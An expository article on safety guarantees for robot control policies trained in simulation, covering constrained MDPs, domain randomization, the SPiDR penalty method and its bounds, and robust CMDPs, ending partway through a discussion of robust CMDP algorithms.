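# Safety guarantees without performance guarantees for simulation-trained policies deployed on hardware

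## What a safety guarantee for a simulation-trained policy says

Engineers who use machine learning to control robots often train a policy in a physics simulator and then load it onto the robot. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Training in simulation is fast and cheap, and a simulated crash breaks nothing, but the policy doesn't run under real physics until it is deployed. A safety guarantee for such a policy is a mathematical result that limits how much harm the policy will do on the real robot, provided that certain assumptions about the robot hold.

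In *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a small remote-controlled race car has to reach a goal position without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena, and it is trained entirely in simulation. Can engineers show, before the car's first real run, that it will keep its collisions within a limit, without promising that it will reach the goal? If they later adjust the policy using runs on the real car, does that change the guarantee?

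### Reward, cost and budget

At each time step t, the policy π chooses an action, which produces a reward r and a cost c. The reward measures progress on the task, which for the race car is mainly how much closer it has come to the goal. The cost measures harm. As and colleagues assign a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy when it is in contact with an obstacle, so that harder collisions have a higher cost, and a cost of 1 for every step outside the arena.

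Totals over a run usually involve discounting, which means multiplying whatever happens at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the very start counts in full and the same collision at step 100 counts for 0.37. The two totals of interest are averages over the chance elements in the starting position, the policy and the physics:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

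C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The training problem is then to

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The goal is to maximize a reward while keeping the expected discounted total of a separate cost within a budget d, the largest such total that counts as safe. A policy that meets this constraint is called feasible. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of a cumulative limit: an electric car's total energy use must stay below what its battery holds until it reaches a charging station.

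A budget limits the expected cost no matter how much reward the policy earns. If we instead subtracted the cost from the reward and maximized the difference, enough progress towards the goal would outweigh a collision. A budget is also convenient because cost has the same mathematical structure as reward, so existing algorithms need little change. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as a reason the expected-cost form is popular.

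The safety constraint C(π) ≤ d does not involve performance, J. A proof that the constraint holds is therefore a complete safety guarantee even if the policy is useless, and a car that never moves will normally satisfy it. This separation also makes safety easier to prove than performance, because an upper bound on the cost is enough. If the bound is below d, C(π) is too, however loose the bound is. A loose bound lowers performance, though, because it excludes policies that are in fact safe.

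### The sim-to-real gap and domain randomization

C(π) depends on the physics as well as the policy. Training measures it in the simulator, but the guarantee has to hold on the real car. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real system respond to the same state and action. Roboticists have worried about this gap for decades. In 1995, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, quoted Rodney Brooks's warning of "a near certainty" that programs which work on simulated robots will fail on real ones.

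*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the sources of the differences between simulation and hardware. Simulators treat robot links as rigid, although real links bend. A battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the motors' torque. Real motors also respond with a lag, often through filters that the manufacturer does not disclose. The race car's training model is simplified and omits all forces between tire and ground. Optimization makes such errors worse than they look, because a policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors that work in its favor. Aljalbout and colleagues stress, however, that a perfect simulator is both impossible and unnecessary, because a policy can transfer well across a considerable gap if its behavior is robust to the differences.

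Domain randomization, the standard way of seeking that robustness, trains a policy across many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed varying a simulator's features from trial to trial so that controllers could not rely on them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network by randomizing textures, lighting and camera positions in rendered images. To randomize physics, engineers first calibrate a simulator against the real machine, which *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes as the usual first step. They then choose a range for each uncertain parameter, such as friction, mass or motor strength. The training program draws many combinations from those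 ranges, runs the policy in each, and improves its average reward. With a safety constraint, the average cost over the simulators must also stay within d.

That average gives weak protection. Suppose nine out of ten simulators have a grippy floor, where the policy's cost is 0, and the tenth has a slippery floor, where its cost is 0.9. The average cost is 0.09, which is within a budget of 0.1, but if the real floor is slippery, the car's cost is nine times the budget.

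Averaging is only part of the problem, because a policy can meet the cost budget in every simulator and still exceed it on the real system. A small example constructed by As and colleagues shows this. From the starting state, each of two actions leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. In every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and action B with probability 0.50. In reality the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, so every simulator is off by 0.05. (The example can be adapted to any error up to 0.25.) With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total cost of reaching the costly state is 9, and the budget is 4.95. Training picks A, which earns more reward and has a simulated cost of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95, just within the budget. On the real system, A costs 0.60 × 9 = 5.4, which exceeds the budget,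 while B would have cost 4.95 and met it.

All the simulators in this example err in the same direction, so drawing more of them would not reveal the error. The example is contrived, with the budget exactly at the edge, and the overshoot of 0.45 shrinks in proportion to the simulators' error. Training against a budget tightened by 0.45 would have led to action B. Still, the example shows that even with good simulators, domain randomization needs a safety margin, and someone has to justify its size.

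### Three meanings of "safe"

So far, "safe" has meant that the expected total cost stays within a budget. Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to write a safety constraint. For a robot's first deployment, the important distinction is whether the constraint requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget, a run to be free of violations with at least some high probability, or violations never to occur.

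If 5% of runs end in a collision and each collision has a cost of 1, the expected cost per run is 0.05. The policy meets a budget of 0.1, but over a hundred independent runs it has a 99.4% chance of at least one collision. The table compares this policy with three others. It ignores discounting and uses the race car's cost, under which any contact with an obstacle or exit from the arena is a violation.

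| What the car does | Expected total cost | Runs with a violation | Expected cost at most 0.1? | At least 99% of runs clean? | Never a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collides at a cost of 1 in 5% of runs | 0.05 | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Brushes an obstacle at a cost of 0.08 in every run | 0.08 | 100% | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves the arena for 50 steps in 0.5% of runs | 0.25 | 0.5% | No | Yes | No |
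| Stays parked | 0 | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An expected-cost budget can be stricter or looser than a limit on the probability of a violation. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state, the expected number of such steps is at least the probability of entering one, as Wachi and colleagues show. An expected count of at most 0.01 therefore ensures that at least 99% of runs have no violation. This bound can fail when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a policy that crashes at step 300 of every run has an expected discounted cost of only about 0.05. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat the two forms as distinct and give a training method that can handle a limit on collision probability directly. Requiring that no violation ever occur is stricter still and usually lowers reward more.

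The phrase "with high probability" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either individual runs or the guarantee itself. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy selected for execution has an expected cost within the budget. Individual runs may still exceed it. Calling a car "safe with 95% probability" could therefore mean that one run in twenty crashes, or that one training effort in twenty produces a policy whose average cost is over budget.

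As and colleagues use the expected-cost form. Their guarantee allows an occasional crash, including one on the first run, even if its assumptions hold.

### What a guarantee attaches to

A guarantee can cover a training procedure by stating that, if certain assumptions hold, any policy that solves the training problem is safe on the real system. *SPiDR* offers a guarantee of this kind. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that such a guarantee does not certify a particular policy for a particular machine. The objection is fair, but the theorem does cover that policy if the assumptions hold for that machine. The procedure just doesn't include a step to check whether they hold.

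A guarantee about one particular policy bounds the expected cost of a finished network on one real system. The bound typically comes with a confidence level, such as 95%, which means the procedure that produced it gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time. This is the natural form for an engineer who has to decide whether to run the policy on that system.

Engineers rarely deploy only one policy. They retrain, and each new policy needs its own deployment decision. If a test passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time, and twenty unsafe policies are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Tangri and Calliess therefore aim for a guarantee that covers every policy deployed over the system's life, with one limit on the total probability of any unsafe deployment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also gives a single guarantee for the whole sequence of policies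 that its algorithm runs while learning.

### What "zero-shot" excludes

Zero-shot safety means meeting the budget on the first real deployment, with no earlier interaction between the learner and the real system. This rules out practice runs on the real car, fine-tuning there, and choosing among several trained policies by trying them out on it. Engineers may still weigh the car, measure its motors and set the randomization ranges accordingly. In practice they nearly always do, so even a zero-shot method uses real-world information. The definition also excludes any adjustment after the first deployment, such as when As and colleagues later tune the penalty weight λ, a training setting, on their robots.

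Deploying a policy after testing it on real data recorded by another policy is a borderline case of zero-shot deployment. Tangri and Calliess test a newly trained candidate policy, which has not yet acted on the real system, against records of a baseline policy that already operates there and is known to be safe. The candidate's deployment is zero-shot in the sense that it acts on the real system only after the test, but the method requires real data from the start.

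Zero-shot transfer is also a weaker claim than zero-shot safety. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training. Their theorem limits constraint violations in the environment that supplies the training runs, which here is a simulator. They also acknowledge that their implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The deployments are therefore evidence, but not proof, that the policies work on hardware.

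Every zero-shot safety guarantee needs assumptions about the real system. Simulated data are the same whatever the real car is like, so any policy that drives at all would crash on some conceivable car, perhaps one whose brakes fail when warm. The assumptions have to rule out such cars. As et al. assume that the real dynamics are close to the average of the randomized simulators, and that the expected future cost changes gradually from one state to the next. Tangri and Calliess place no limit on the simulator's error, but assume that the baseline policy is safe, that costs have a known maximum, and that the candidate's actions don't differ too much from the baseline's. A guarantee is only as credible as its assumptions, and an assumption about how far the simulator is from reality is hard to justify without real data.

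Researchers have pursued this kind of guarantee in four main ways. Penalized training adds a penalty to the simulated cost wherever randomized simulators disagree, which leaves a margin for the simulators' errors. Worst-case optimization searches for a policy that stays within budget under the most damaging physics in a specified set, and some of its algorithms also guarantee something about reward. Testing on recorded data uses a baseline policy's records to compute an upper bound on a candidate policy's cost, and allows the candidate to run on the machine only once that bound is within the budget. With a run-time fallback, the learner acts on the real system, and a conservative policy takes over when continuing might break the budget.

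## Guaranteeing safety by penalizing uncertain behavior in training

Penalized training keeps domain randomization and changes only the cost, raising it wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ. A policy that relies on poorly modeled physics, such as a car's skid, then looks more harmful in simulation than one that stays where the predictions agree. One version, by As and colleagues, is SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization).

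Earlier methods also penalize uncertainty. *MOPO* (2020) trains policies on a model learned from recorded data and lowers the reward wherever that model is uncertain. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) raises the cost instead, and proves that a large enough penalty keeps policies safe despite errors in the learned model. Penalizing the cost suits a safety constraint better, because reward can't offset a cost that counts towards a budget. Both methods learn their models from data on the real system, whereas SPiDR takes its models from domain randomization, so its guarantee can apply to the robot's first run.

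### Why domain randomization alone is not safe

A policy that drives faster or cuts closer to obstacles usually earns more reward and has a higher cost. Training therefore tends to produce policies that use up the whole cost budget in simulation. If the simulators underestimate the cost even slightly, such a policy exceeds the budget on the real robot.

The two-action example from the previous section shows this. This time the simulators' error is 0.1. In every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.5, while the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. As before, γ is 0.9 and entering the costly state costs 9 in total. Action A therefore costs 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 in every simulator and 6.3 in reality, while B costs 4.5 and 5.4. The budget is 5.4. Domain randomization again picks A, and the real cost is 0.9 too high. The only safe policy is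 to take B every time.

Wider randomization ranges don't necessarily solve the problem. As and colleagues tried them on the race car in a sim-to-sim test, where a different simulator stands in for the real system. They widened the throttle parameter's range in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still exceeded its budget. No throttle setting can restore the tire forces that the training simulator omits. Randomization covers errors in the parameters that engineers chose to vary, but the simulator's equations can also be wrong.

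To work out how large an allowance for error must be, we need a measure of the simulator's error and a way to convert it into extra cost.

### The Wasserstein distance

For a given state and action, the simulator and the real system each have a probability distribution over next states. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the possible next states, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves.

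If the simulator predicts with certainty that the car will be at 2.00 m, and the real car always ends up at 2.03 m, all the probability has to move 3 cm, so the distance is 0.03 m. In the two-action example, the costly state is at position 1 and the harmless state is at position 2. For action A, the simulator gives position 1 a probability of 0.6, and the true probability is 0.7. A tenth of the probability has to move one unit, so the distance is 0.1, and it is the same for action B.

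Formally, for two distributions P and Q,

D(P, Q) = the minimum of E[distance between X and Y],

where X is a draw from P, Y is a draw from Q, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing the draws. Any particular pairing gives an upper bound. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on sim-to-real transfer for multi-agent control, uses this fact: carrying out the same action in the simulator and in reality is one way of pairing the outcomes, so the average distance between them is at least as large as the Wasserstein distance.

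Tangri and Calliess use total variation distance in their own analysis of simulator quality. It measures how much probability is in the wrong place, but not how far it is from the right place. In the two-action example it is also 0.1. For the car at 2.00 m instead of 2.03 m, it is 1, the largest possible value, and would be no larger if the simulator were wrong by a kilometer. A good physics simulator is slightly wrong about almost everything, so a measure that treats small and large errors alike would produce an allowance too large to be useful.

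Small errors in the next state are harmless only if nearby states lead to similar future costs. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost that the policy accumulates on the real system from state s onward. As and colleagues assume that V is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most L_C per unit of distance between states. In the example, V is 10 in the costly state and 0 in the harmless state one unit away, so L_C = 10.

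The Lipschitz assumption links the distance to the cost. Pair the simulated and real next states in the way that minimizes their average distance. Within each pair, V differs by at most L_C times the distance, so on average

|E[V(simulated next state)] − E[V(real next state)]| ≤ L_C · D(s, a),

where D(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions for state s and action a. (As and colleagues define distance differently in the Lipschitz assumption and in the Wasserstein distance, but a larger L_C absorbs the discrepancy.)

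*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that values are Lipschitz whenever the dynamics and rewards are, and the same reasoning applies to costs. But the costs used for real robots are often not Lipschitz. The race car's cost jumps by 1 when the car leaves the arena. The cost for As and colleagues' other robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint enters the outer quarter of its range. Two almost identical states on either side of such a threshold differ in cost by 1, so strictly speaking no finite L_C exists.

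Engineers can easily remove the jump in the cost by replacing it with a steep ramp that starts just before the threshold and reaches the full cost there. The new cost is never lower than the old one, so a policy that is safe under the ramp is also safe under the jump. Abrupt changes in the dynamics are harder to remove. A car that just clips an obstacle then follows a very different trajectory from one that just misses it, which can make L_C extremely large.

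### From simulated cost to real cost

To bound the real cost of a fixed policy π, we consider hybrid runs in which one fixed simulator determines the first k transitions and real physics determines the rest. When k = 0, the whole run is real, and its expected cost is C_real(π). As k grows, the expected cost approaches C_sim(π), because discounting shrinks the costs incurred after the switch.

The hybrid that switches after k transitions and the one that switches after k + 1 are identical until the robot reaches state s_k and takes action a_k. Real physics then produces the next state in the first hybrid, while the simulator produces it in the second. After that, real physics governs both. Their expected costs differ only because the next states may have different future costs, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ^(k+1).

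Adding these differences for every k gives the whole difference between the simulated and real cost. Each intermediate hybrid appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum:

C_sim(π) − C_real(π) = Σ γ^(k+1) · E[V(simulated next state) − V(real next state)],

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, … and the states and actions come from runs in the simulator. In the example, simulator and reality differ only at the first transition, so the sum for action A has a single nonzero term, 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.7 × 10) = −0.9. That is exactly 5.4 − 6.3.

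Replacing each difference in V by its upper limit L_C · D(s_k, a_k) gives

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + E[Σ γ^k · γ · L_C · D(s_k, a_k)].

Averaging both sides over the randomized simulators gives Lemma 4.1, the central lemma of *SPiDR*. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a gap term, which sums the simulators' errors along the policy's path and converts them into cost.

The gap term depends only on states that the policy visits in simulation, so it doesn't matter if the simulator models skids very poorly when the policy drives gently. If the gentle policy would skid on the real floor, the real and simulated next states would diverge at the state where the skid begins. The policy visits that state in simulation, so the gap term would include the error.

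The lemma also accounts for the weakness of averaging. In the earlier example of nine grippy simulators and a slippery one, the average cost was 0.09, but the cost on a slippery real floor was 0.9. The gap term must then be at least 0.81, which far exceeds the budget of 0.1.

The real system doesn't have to be one of the randomized simulators, or even lie within their range, because the lemma directly uses the distance from each simulator to the real system. The bound still holds in the two-action example, where no simulator has the real probabilities.

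Small errors add up quickly, though. Suppose γ = 0.99, the future cost changes by at most 1 per meter, and the simulator misplaces the car by 1 cm at every step. Each step adds 0.99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the gap term, and the discounted total is about 1. If the budget is 0.1, even a policy with no simulated cost would need a simulator accurate to about a millimeter per step.

Results of this kind go back to the simulation lemma that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) derives that lemma from the Bellman equation, which splits a state's value into its immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The resulting bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. SPiDR's bound has only one explicit factor of 1/(1 − γ), but L_C can include another, as in the two-action example, where L_C = 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

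### The safety theorem and its conditions

Since the gap term is a discounted sum, training can treat it as an additional cost. At each step, the training program replaces the cost c(s, a) with

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · L_C · (the largest D(s, a) over all the simulators in the range).

Let C̃(π) be the expected discounted total of c̃, averaged over the simulators. By the lemma, C_real(π) ≤ C̃(π) for every policy π. The safety guarantee, Theorem 4.2, is therefore that if training finds a policy with C̃(π) ≤ d, then C_real(π) ≤ d and the policy is safe on the real system.

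In the two-action example, the penalty is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9. It applies only once, at the start, because the simulators are exactly right about what happens afterwards. It raises the cost of action A from 5.4 to 6.3, which is over the budget, and the cost of action B from 4.5 to 5.4, which just meets it. Training now picks B, since any policy that sometimes takes A would exceed the budget. The penalized costs equal the real ones, so the bound has no slack in this example.

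One of the theorem's conditions is that at least one policy meets the budget with the penalty included. If none does, only a better simulator or cautious learning on the real system can help, according to As and colleagues. The condition is usually easy to meet for a robot that can stand still, since simulators' predictions rarely differ for a stationary robot, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any useful policy will meet the budget.

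For the safety guarantee to hold, training must also produce a policy that keeps C̃(π) within d. The policy need not maximize reward, because the proof doesn't use the reward. Deep learning algorithms can produce a policy that exceeds d or misestimate C̃(π), but engineers can check the result by running the finished policy in many new simulations, without risk to the robot.

The penalty must be at least as large as the true gap, which is hard to ensure because engineers know neither L_C nor the distance to the real system, and As et al. acknowledge that estimating them would take real data. Too large a penalty still keeps the policy safe, but too small a penalty may not.

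The setup also requires the simulator and the real system to have the same cost function and the same distribution of starting states. Tangri and Calliess's bound has an extra term for differences in the starting state, but SPiDR assumes there are none. That assumption is reasonable for the race car, which As and colleagues placed at roughly the same spot before each real run. The next state must also depend only on the current state and action. A drop in battery voltage or a lag in the motor violates this condition unless the state includes the battery's charge or the motor's recent commands.

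### An extra factor in the published penalty

In Equation 4, As and colleagues write the penalty with an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ), as γ · L_C/(1 − γ) times the largest distance. This seems to be a mistake. Their lemma writes the gap term as an average over the states and actions that the policy visits, weighting step k by (1 − γ)γ^k. These weights add up to 1, whereas the weights γ^k in a discounted sum add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the lemma includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ) to convert the average into a discounted sum.

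The budget in the penalized problem, however, applies to an ordinary discounted sum, which already contains that factor, so including it in the per-step penalty counts it twice. The published proof of Theorem 4.2 is consistent with a per-step penalty of γ · L_C · D, without the extra factor. Ma and colleagues, who use the same weighted average and the same kind of budget, also omit the factor from their per-step penalty.

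The table shows the effect on the two-action example, where the budget is 5.4.

| Action | Cost in every simulator | Real cost | Simulated cost plus 0.9 | Simulated cost plus 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| B | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

With the extra factor, the penalty is 9 instead of 0.9, and neither action is feasible. At γ = 0.99, the penalty would be a hundred times too large. The safety proof still holds despite this error, because a policy that meets the budget with an inflated penalty also meets it with the correct one. But the error makes the budget much harder to meet, and if no policy can meet it, the theorem guarantees nothing. The algorithm avoids the error because it replaces the whole coefficient with a number that engineers choose.

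### The algorithm

To get a penalty that a computer can calculate, SPiDR uses the simulators' disagreement with one another in place of their distance from reality. The training program draws many simulators at random, as in ordinary domain randomization, and gives each of them an ensemble of n further simulators drawn from the same ranges. It then repeats these steps in each simulator:

1. The policy chooses an action in the current state.
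2. The main simulator produces the reward, the cost and the next state.
3. Each of the n ensemble members starts from the same state and action and predicts the next state.
4. The program computes the variance of the n predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds the variances together.
5. It multiplies this total by the penalty weight λ, adds the result to the cost, and continues from the main simulator's next state.

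A CMDP solver, which is any algorithm for maximizing reward within a cost budget, then uses the recorded runs to improve the policy.

Suppose four ensemble members predict the car's speed after a gentle turn as 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 m/s. The variance is 0.00005, and with λ = 10 the penalty is 0.0005. After a sharp turn at full throttle, they predict 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m/s. The variance is then 0.05 and the penalty is 0.5, a thousand times as large. A policy that makes many sharp turns will soon use up its budget, even if it never hits anything in simulation.

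Each ensemble member predicts only one step ahead rather than simulating its own trajectory, so each ordinary step requires n additional simulator steps, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. As and colleagues found that ensembles of up to 32 members slowed training only marginally.

The method leaves the rest of the training program alone. As and colleagues wanted a safe method that roboticists could use without rebuilding their domain randomization pipelines, and they paired SPiDR with several existing solvers. One of these, CRPO, checks the estimated cost before each policy update. If the cost is over budget, the update lowers the cost, and otherwise it raises the reward. Another, the primal-dual method, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and increases the multiple while the policy is over budget. Both solvers treat the penalty as part of the cost, so neither has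 to be modified.

Worst-case optimization is more demanding because it has to search for the most damaging physics while it trains the policy, and the physics that most reduces the reward may differ from the physics that most increases the cost. SPiDR avoids this search by adding the allowance for error to the cost beforehand.

The theorem requires λ times the variance to be at least as large as the true gap. This isn't guaranteed, because the simulators can agree and all be wrong. As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic" on their conference poster, and they prove that it bounds the gap under further assumptions. They suggest starting with a value of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. Engineers can work out this value in simulation, although As and colleagues went on to adjust λ using runs on the robots.

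### Why not just tighten the budget?

Training with a smaller budget is a simpler way to leave room for error. In the two-action example, it works as well as the penalty because the simulators underestimate both actions by the same amount.

The error usually varies between behaviors. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the car can take either of two routes. A slow route between two obstacles has a simulated cost of 0.08, and the simulators' errors could add at most 0.01. A fast route that skids around the obstacles has a simulated cost of 0.05, but errors could add as much as 0.06. An exact penalty raises the slow route's cost to 0.09, which is within the budget, and the fast route's cost to 0.11, which exceeds it.

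No single reduction in the budget gives the same result. Reducing it by 0.06, enough to cover the worst error, leaves a training budget of 0.04 and rules out both routes. Reducing it by 0.03 leaves 0.07, which allows the skidding route and rules out the slow one, although only the slow one is certain to be safe.

The main reason As and colleagues prefer the penalty is that tightening the budget amounts to adding the same penalty in every state, including those the simulator models well. Disagreement among simulators is far from uniform. In a simulated task where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, they found that the disagreement grew with the size of the push and, for any push, peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where a tiny difference in force determines which way it falls.

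The training budget also can't be tightened below zero. Costs are never negative, so no policy could meet such a budget, even if the robot could avoid all the uncertain states. Budgets close to zero are hard for the solvers too. When As and colleagues trained the race car with a budget of zero, the solver failed to find a policy that met it, and the real car exceeded its actual budget.

The penalty also discourages behavior that is safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that the penalty can become too conservative and hinder learning when the randomization ranges are wide, and that As and colleagues used very limited randomization in training. Ma and colleagues found a similar difficulty with learned models, where the penalty their theory required was so large that the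 problem might have no solution. Narrower ranges lower the penalty by making the ensemble agree more, but they don't bring the simulators closer to reality. Engineers who want the guarantee to hold may therefore have to accept a large penalty, and Theorem 4.2 doesn't limit how much reward they lose as a result.

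## Guaranteeing performance as well as safety

A stronger guarantee than Theorem 4.2 would show that the policy is safe and that no other safe policy earns much more reward. Several groups have tried to prove such a guarantee, and in 2026 one of the most ambitious results turned out to be wrong.

### Why safety can be proved alone

A safety proof concerns only the policy that training produced. Any upper bound on that policy's real cost is enough if it is at most the limit d, even if the bound comes from an inflated penalty.

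A proof of near-optimal performance concerns every other policy as well. Let π* be the policy with the highest real reward among those whose real cost is within the budget. A policy π is near-optimal, to within a tolerance ε, if

J_real(π) ≥ J_real(π*) − ε.

A performance guarantee requires a lower bound on the reward of π and an upper bound on the reward of π*. Nobody has identified π*, and training may have discarded it. A larger penalty makes the safety proof more secure but discards more policies. Unlike methods that learn on the real system, a zero-shot method can't collect data about the policies it has discarded.

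In the earlier race car example, the car can take a slow route between two obstacles or a fast route that skids around them. The penalty raises the fast route's cost from 0.05 to 0.11, so training picks the slow route. If the simulators are right about the skid, the fast route's real cost is 0.05 and it was safe. If it would also have earned a reward of 10, compared with 6 for the slow route, training has given up 4 units of reward, and no calculation about the slow route can reveal the loss.

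### When pessimism goes too far

As the penalty weight λ grows, the race car has fewer and fewer routes available, until it creeps forward or stays parked. The safety guarantee holds throughout. This failure is easy to notice and breaks nothing, but it leaves the engineers without a useful robot.

Many machines have no equivalent of parking. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and every way of staying in the air depends on aerodynamics that the simulators may predict differently. Suppose even the gentlest flying has a penalty of 0.002 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 0.2, which is twice a budget of 0.1 before we count any actual harm. The penalized problem then has no feasible policy, although the real aircraft may be able to fly safely. A legged robot has a similar problem, because it may fall if it freezes its joints mid-stride.

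A solver returns a policy even when no feasible policy exists. CRPO, for example, would lower the cost throughout training and never optimize the reward. The resulting policy might be safe in reality, but Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply to it.

### A lower bound on real reward

The telescoping argument behind Lemma 4.1 works for any discounted total, including reward. Let V now be the expected future reward on the real system, and suppose it changes by at most L_R per unit of distance between states. Then for any one simulator,

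J_real(π) ≥ J_sim(π) − E[Σ γ^k · γ · L_R · D(s_k, a_k)].

In the two-action example, the costly state also gives a reward of 1 per step, so each action's total reward equals its total cost. When the simulators' error is 0.1, action B has a simulated reward of 4.5 and a gap term of 0.9, so its real reward must be at least 3.6. Its real reward is 5.4.

Engineers could train against this bound by subtracting the gap term from the reward, much as *MOPO* does with learned models. They would then have a guaranteed minimum for the robot's performance if they knew L_R and the distance to reality. But they couldn't tell from a guaranteed minimum of 3.6 whether another safe policy would have earned 6 or 60.

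By the same argument, a policy's real reward is at most its simulated reward plus the gap term. Suppose π* meets the penalized budget and training finds the policy with the highest simulated reward. That policy scores at least as well as π* in simulation, so its real reward falls short of π*'s by at most the sum of the two policies' gap terms, which would be a near-optimality result.

However, π* may not meet the penalized budget. Its simulated cost can exceed its real cost by as much as its total penalty, and training adds that penalty to the simulated cost. So π* is certain to qualify only if its real cost is below the budget by at least twice its total penalty. The policies with the highest reward tend to use up the whole budget, so π* will rarely leave such a margin. In general, the argument shows only that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that leaves this margin.

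### Optimizing against the worst model

Another approach is to specify a set U of models that might describe the real system, known as an uncertainty set, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

maximize over π: min over P in U of J_P(π), subject to max over P in U of C_P(π) ≤ d.

Researchers call this a robust CMDP. If the real physics belongs to U, every feasible policy is safe on the real robot and earns at least its worst-case reward. The optimal policy has the highest worst-case reward of any feasible policy, but it may not be near-optimal on the real robot. For example, if U includes an icy floor, the constraint excludes every policy that would crash on ice, even if it would do well on the carpet in the laboratory. In this literature, "near-optimal" means close to the best worst-case reward.

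The real physics has to be in U, whereas Lemma 4.1 allows it to lie outside the range of the simulators. In the two-action example, all the simulators are identical and wrong, so a set containing only them would give no protection. If the engineers widen the set to let each action's probability of reaching the costly state differ from its simulated value by up to 0.1, the worst-case cost is 6.3 for action A and 5.4 for action B. With a budget of 5.4, the only feasible policy is to take B every time, as with the exact penalty.

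However, cost and reward have different worst-case models. Action B's cost is highest when it leads to the costly state with probability 0.6, but its reward is lowest, at 3.6, when that probability is 0.4, because the same state provides the reward. No real system has both probabilities, so the robust problem guards against a worst-case cost and a worst-case reward that can't occur together.

The standard solution methods also fail because of this mismatch. For example, the primal-dual method combines reward and cost into a single total, but when the two have different worst models, that total no longer describes any one system. The solver also has to find the worst models again whenever the policy changes.

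The difficulty depends on the shape of the set. In a rectangular set, the next-state probabilities can take their worst values separately for each state and action. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which formulates a robust problem with a limit on peak cost instead of total cost, notes that rectangular sets often allow efficient step-by-step calculation. For other sets, even evaluating one policy is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large problem.

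Rectangular sets are poorly suited to robots, though. A real floor has roughly the same friction from one moment to the next, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery while a car brakes and grippy when it then accelerates towards an obstacle. A policy that withstands every such combination is more cautious than any real floor requires.

### Results for robust CMDPs

In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) presented what they described as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP. The usual method changes the policy in small steps, each in a direction that combines improving reward with reducing cost. They gave an example with only two models in which these two directions cancel out and training stops at a policy that is clearly not the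 best.

Their alternative, the epigraph form, sets a target for the worst-case reward and looks for a policy that reaches the target and meets the budget. Each update works on whichever requirement the policy misses by more, so the two update directions never have to be added together. The algorithm raises the target if the search succeeds and lowers it if not, halving the range of possible targets each time. The claimed guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, accurate estimates of the worst-case totals and their gradients, and a starting distribution that gives every state some probability.

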